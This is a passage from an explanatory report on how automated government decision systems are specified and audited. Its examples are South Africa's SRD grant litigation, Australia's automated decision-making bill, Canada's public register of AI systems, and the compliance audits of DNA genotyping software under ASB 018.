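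The databases were also out of date, so people stayed on lists of students, taxpayers or unemployment claimants after they should have come off them. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that if the records were one to two years old, 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million, would be wrongly rejected. Rejected applicants could appeal, but the regulations barred them from submitting new evidence, so someone with a payslip proving that a record was out of date couldn't use it.

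Twala also objected to the R624 threshold itself. When the government adopted it in 2022, it matched the country's food poverty line, the income a person needs to buy enough food. By 2023 the line had risen to R760, but the government had not raised the threshold and offered no reason for dropping the link. Twala declared the threshold invalid but did not choose a new one, and instead ordered the government to plan an increase that takes account of inflation and the poverty lines.

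The judgment relies on an earlier ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court about water supply in Johannesburg. The Constitutional Court held that when people challenge a policy on social rights, the government must disclose the research it did, the alternatives it considered and why it chose that policy. For a threshold, this duty is stronger than any in the table because the government must defend the number as well as reveal it, but it applies only after somebody sues.

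The litigation has been slow. The case began in July 2023, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), and the government appealed against Twala's ruling. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the applicants told the judges about a 33% error rate in the database checks and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. The rejection rate would be less alarming if most original decisions were right, but an appeal that excludes new evidence can't show whether they were. Damons reports that, as of 25 November, the court had not given judgment and the government was holding back a permanent replacement for the grant until it did.

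Publishing the regulations did help the people who sued, because anyone could compare R624 with the poverty line without seeing any software. The regulations were less useful for discovering that the agency counted a neighbour's R700 as income, because that choice was part of how it ran its bank check. An auditor checking conformance would have passed or failed the same rejection depending on how they read "income", which the regulations did not define.

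### Australia's unfinished framework

In July 2026, Australia's government announced that its Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies (Pollock 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* describes a private member's bill, introduced on 7 September, that would create a mandatory framework. Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* adds that the bill would carry out two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations and provide for transparency, human oversight and rights of review. According to an article on Chaney's website (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own version.

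A smaller duty takes effect sooner, on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must begin to include key details about automated decisions, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's guide *Automated Decision Making* (2025). A privacy policy is the same for everyone, so a claimant can learn from it that software is involved but not why the software selected her claim. The larger framework will determine whether Australians get anything an auditor could use.

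### 409 entries in Canada

In November 2025 the Canadian federal government released a public register of 409 AI systems, some in use and others still in development, from 42 departments and agencies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied every entry. They counted what the entries recorded about users, developers and data, then coded the descriptions using a framework that covers the algorithm, the organisation around it and the judgment left to staff. They also treated omissions as findings.

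The register has fields for a system's purpose, users, capabilities, data sources and expected results, among others. Das and colleagues list no field for a target variable, a constraint or a threshold. About a quarter of entries (24.4%) don't specify their data, and some others give only a phrase such as "internal documents". Many describe tasks that are bound to produce errors, such as classification, without mentioning errors. Although 86% of the systems are for government employees, the entries rarely explain how those employees learn to interpret the output or when they may disregard it.

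One border agency tool searches for risky travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. It ranks possible matches and raises flags. The entry doesn't specify whether officers must act on a flag or may treat it as advice, so an auditor who found 50 ignored flags couldn't tell whether anyone had broken a rule. Another tool verifies identity documents automatically "when certain criteria are met", but its entry omits the criteria, which an auditor would need.

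Some entries define the system's target more precisely. One employment insurance system identifies cases where recalculating a benefit would change nothing. An auditor with access to the files could recalculate 200 of those cases to see how often the system was right. She still couldn't check conformance without knowing the confidence level required to put a case in that group.

The government presented the register mainly as a way to reduce duplication and help departments work more efficiently, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed specification. Canada has a separate duty to assess the impact of automated decisions and publish the results, but Das and colleagues cite research that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Das and colleagues also couldn't find Chinook, a well-known tool for processing visa applications, under that name in the register. It may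 be listed under another name, but an applicant searching for "Chinook" wouldn't find it.

The study examined documents, so it can't show how well any of the systems work or whether departments keep fuller specifications in their own files. The coding also involved judgment, and the researchers settled disagreements by discussion without measuring how often they had agreed. The missing fields are easier to verify than the wider argument that the register makes AI look like reliable equipment instead of a source of decisions people can dispute. An easy improvement would be to add a line to each entry giving the specification's version number, the name of the official who owns it, and who may ask to see it.

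### Five audits that complied

A law can also require an audit, or a court can reward one, and the quality of the audit then depends on the standard the auditor follows. American crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA samples that may contain material from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. Laboratories worldwide have used one leading program, STRmix, in more than 690,000 cases.

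Before using such a program in real cases, a laboratory must test it on samples like those it expects to receive. The tests are supposed to establish an operating range, such as mixtures of up to four people with at least a certain amount of DNA. This range is a constraint that some judges enforce. In two cases, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

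The standard for these tests is ASB 018, which a forensic standards body published in 2020. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats the tests as audits and examines five public reports from laboratories of different sizes. It concludes that all five could count as compliant with the standard's formal requirements. It then works out, from the standard and its accompanying factsheet, what an audit was meant to achieve, and finds that all five stages of the process fell short of that, from choosing what to test to communicating the results.

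The standard calls for audits of the whole process, including the people involved. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample before running the program, and that estimate can change the result considerably. The reports mostly covered the program alone. The standard also calls for laboratories to restrict their use of the program after seeing where it failed, but the reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They also left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims.

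Suppose a laboratory tests 20 DNA mixtures, each from five people, and gets a misleading ratio for six of them. The sensible response is to stop using the program on five-person mixtures. But under a requirement to "address" such mixtures, the laboratory could comply by reporting that it had tested 20, describing the six results as normal for small amounts of DNA, and continuing to use the program. A defence lawyer who read the report would find no stated limit that the laboratory had exceeded.

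Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to the wording of ASB 018. The standard leaves important concepts undefined and tells laboratories to "consider" or "address" matters without setting a minimum amount of testing. It also treats each part of the audit separately, so it does not require a laboratory to impose a restriction when results are bad. The audit standard therefore has the same defect as a vague specification. Worse, one federal judge counted a program's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting its results.

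Five reports are too few to show how common the problem is, and a laboratory may have done more testing than it wrote up. But one clear example is enough to show that a poor audit can comply, and Jin and colleagues present five. They recommend that standards state who must do what, the minimum work required and the steps that connect a test to its consequences. They also want people from outside the laboratories to help write the standards, since laboratories have an interest in keeping them flexible.

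The housing agency's law could easily repeat the mistake. If it read, "The agency shall consider whether its review threshold remains appropriate," the head of payments could comply by thinking about it briefly every July. A stricter version might read, "Each July, independent specialists shall check 300 randomly chosen claims below the threshold. If more than 15 payments are wrong in either direction, the head of payments shall change the threshold or publish a reason for keeping it." Someone would have to defend the 300 and the 15, and a claimants' group that thought both were too lenient could object to those specific numbers.
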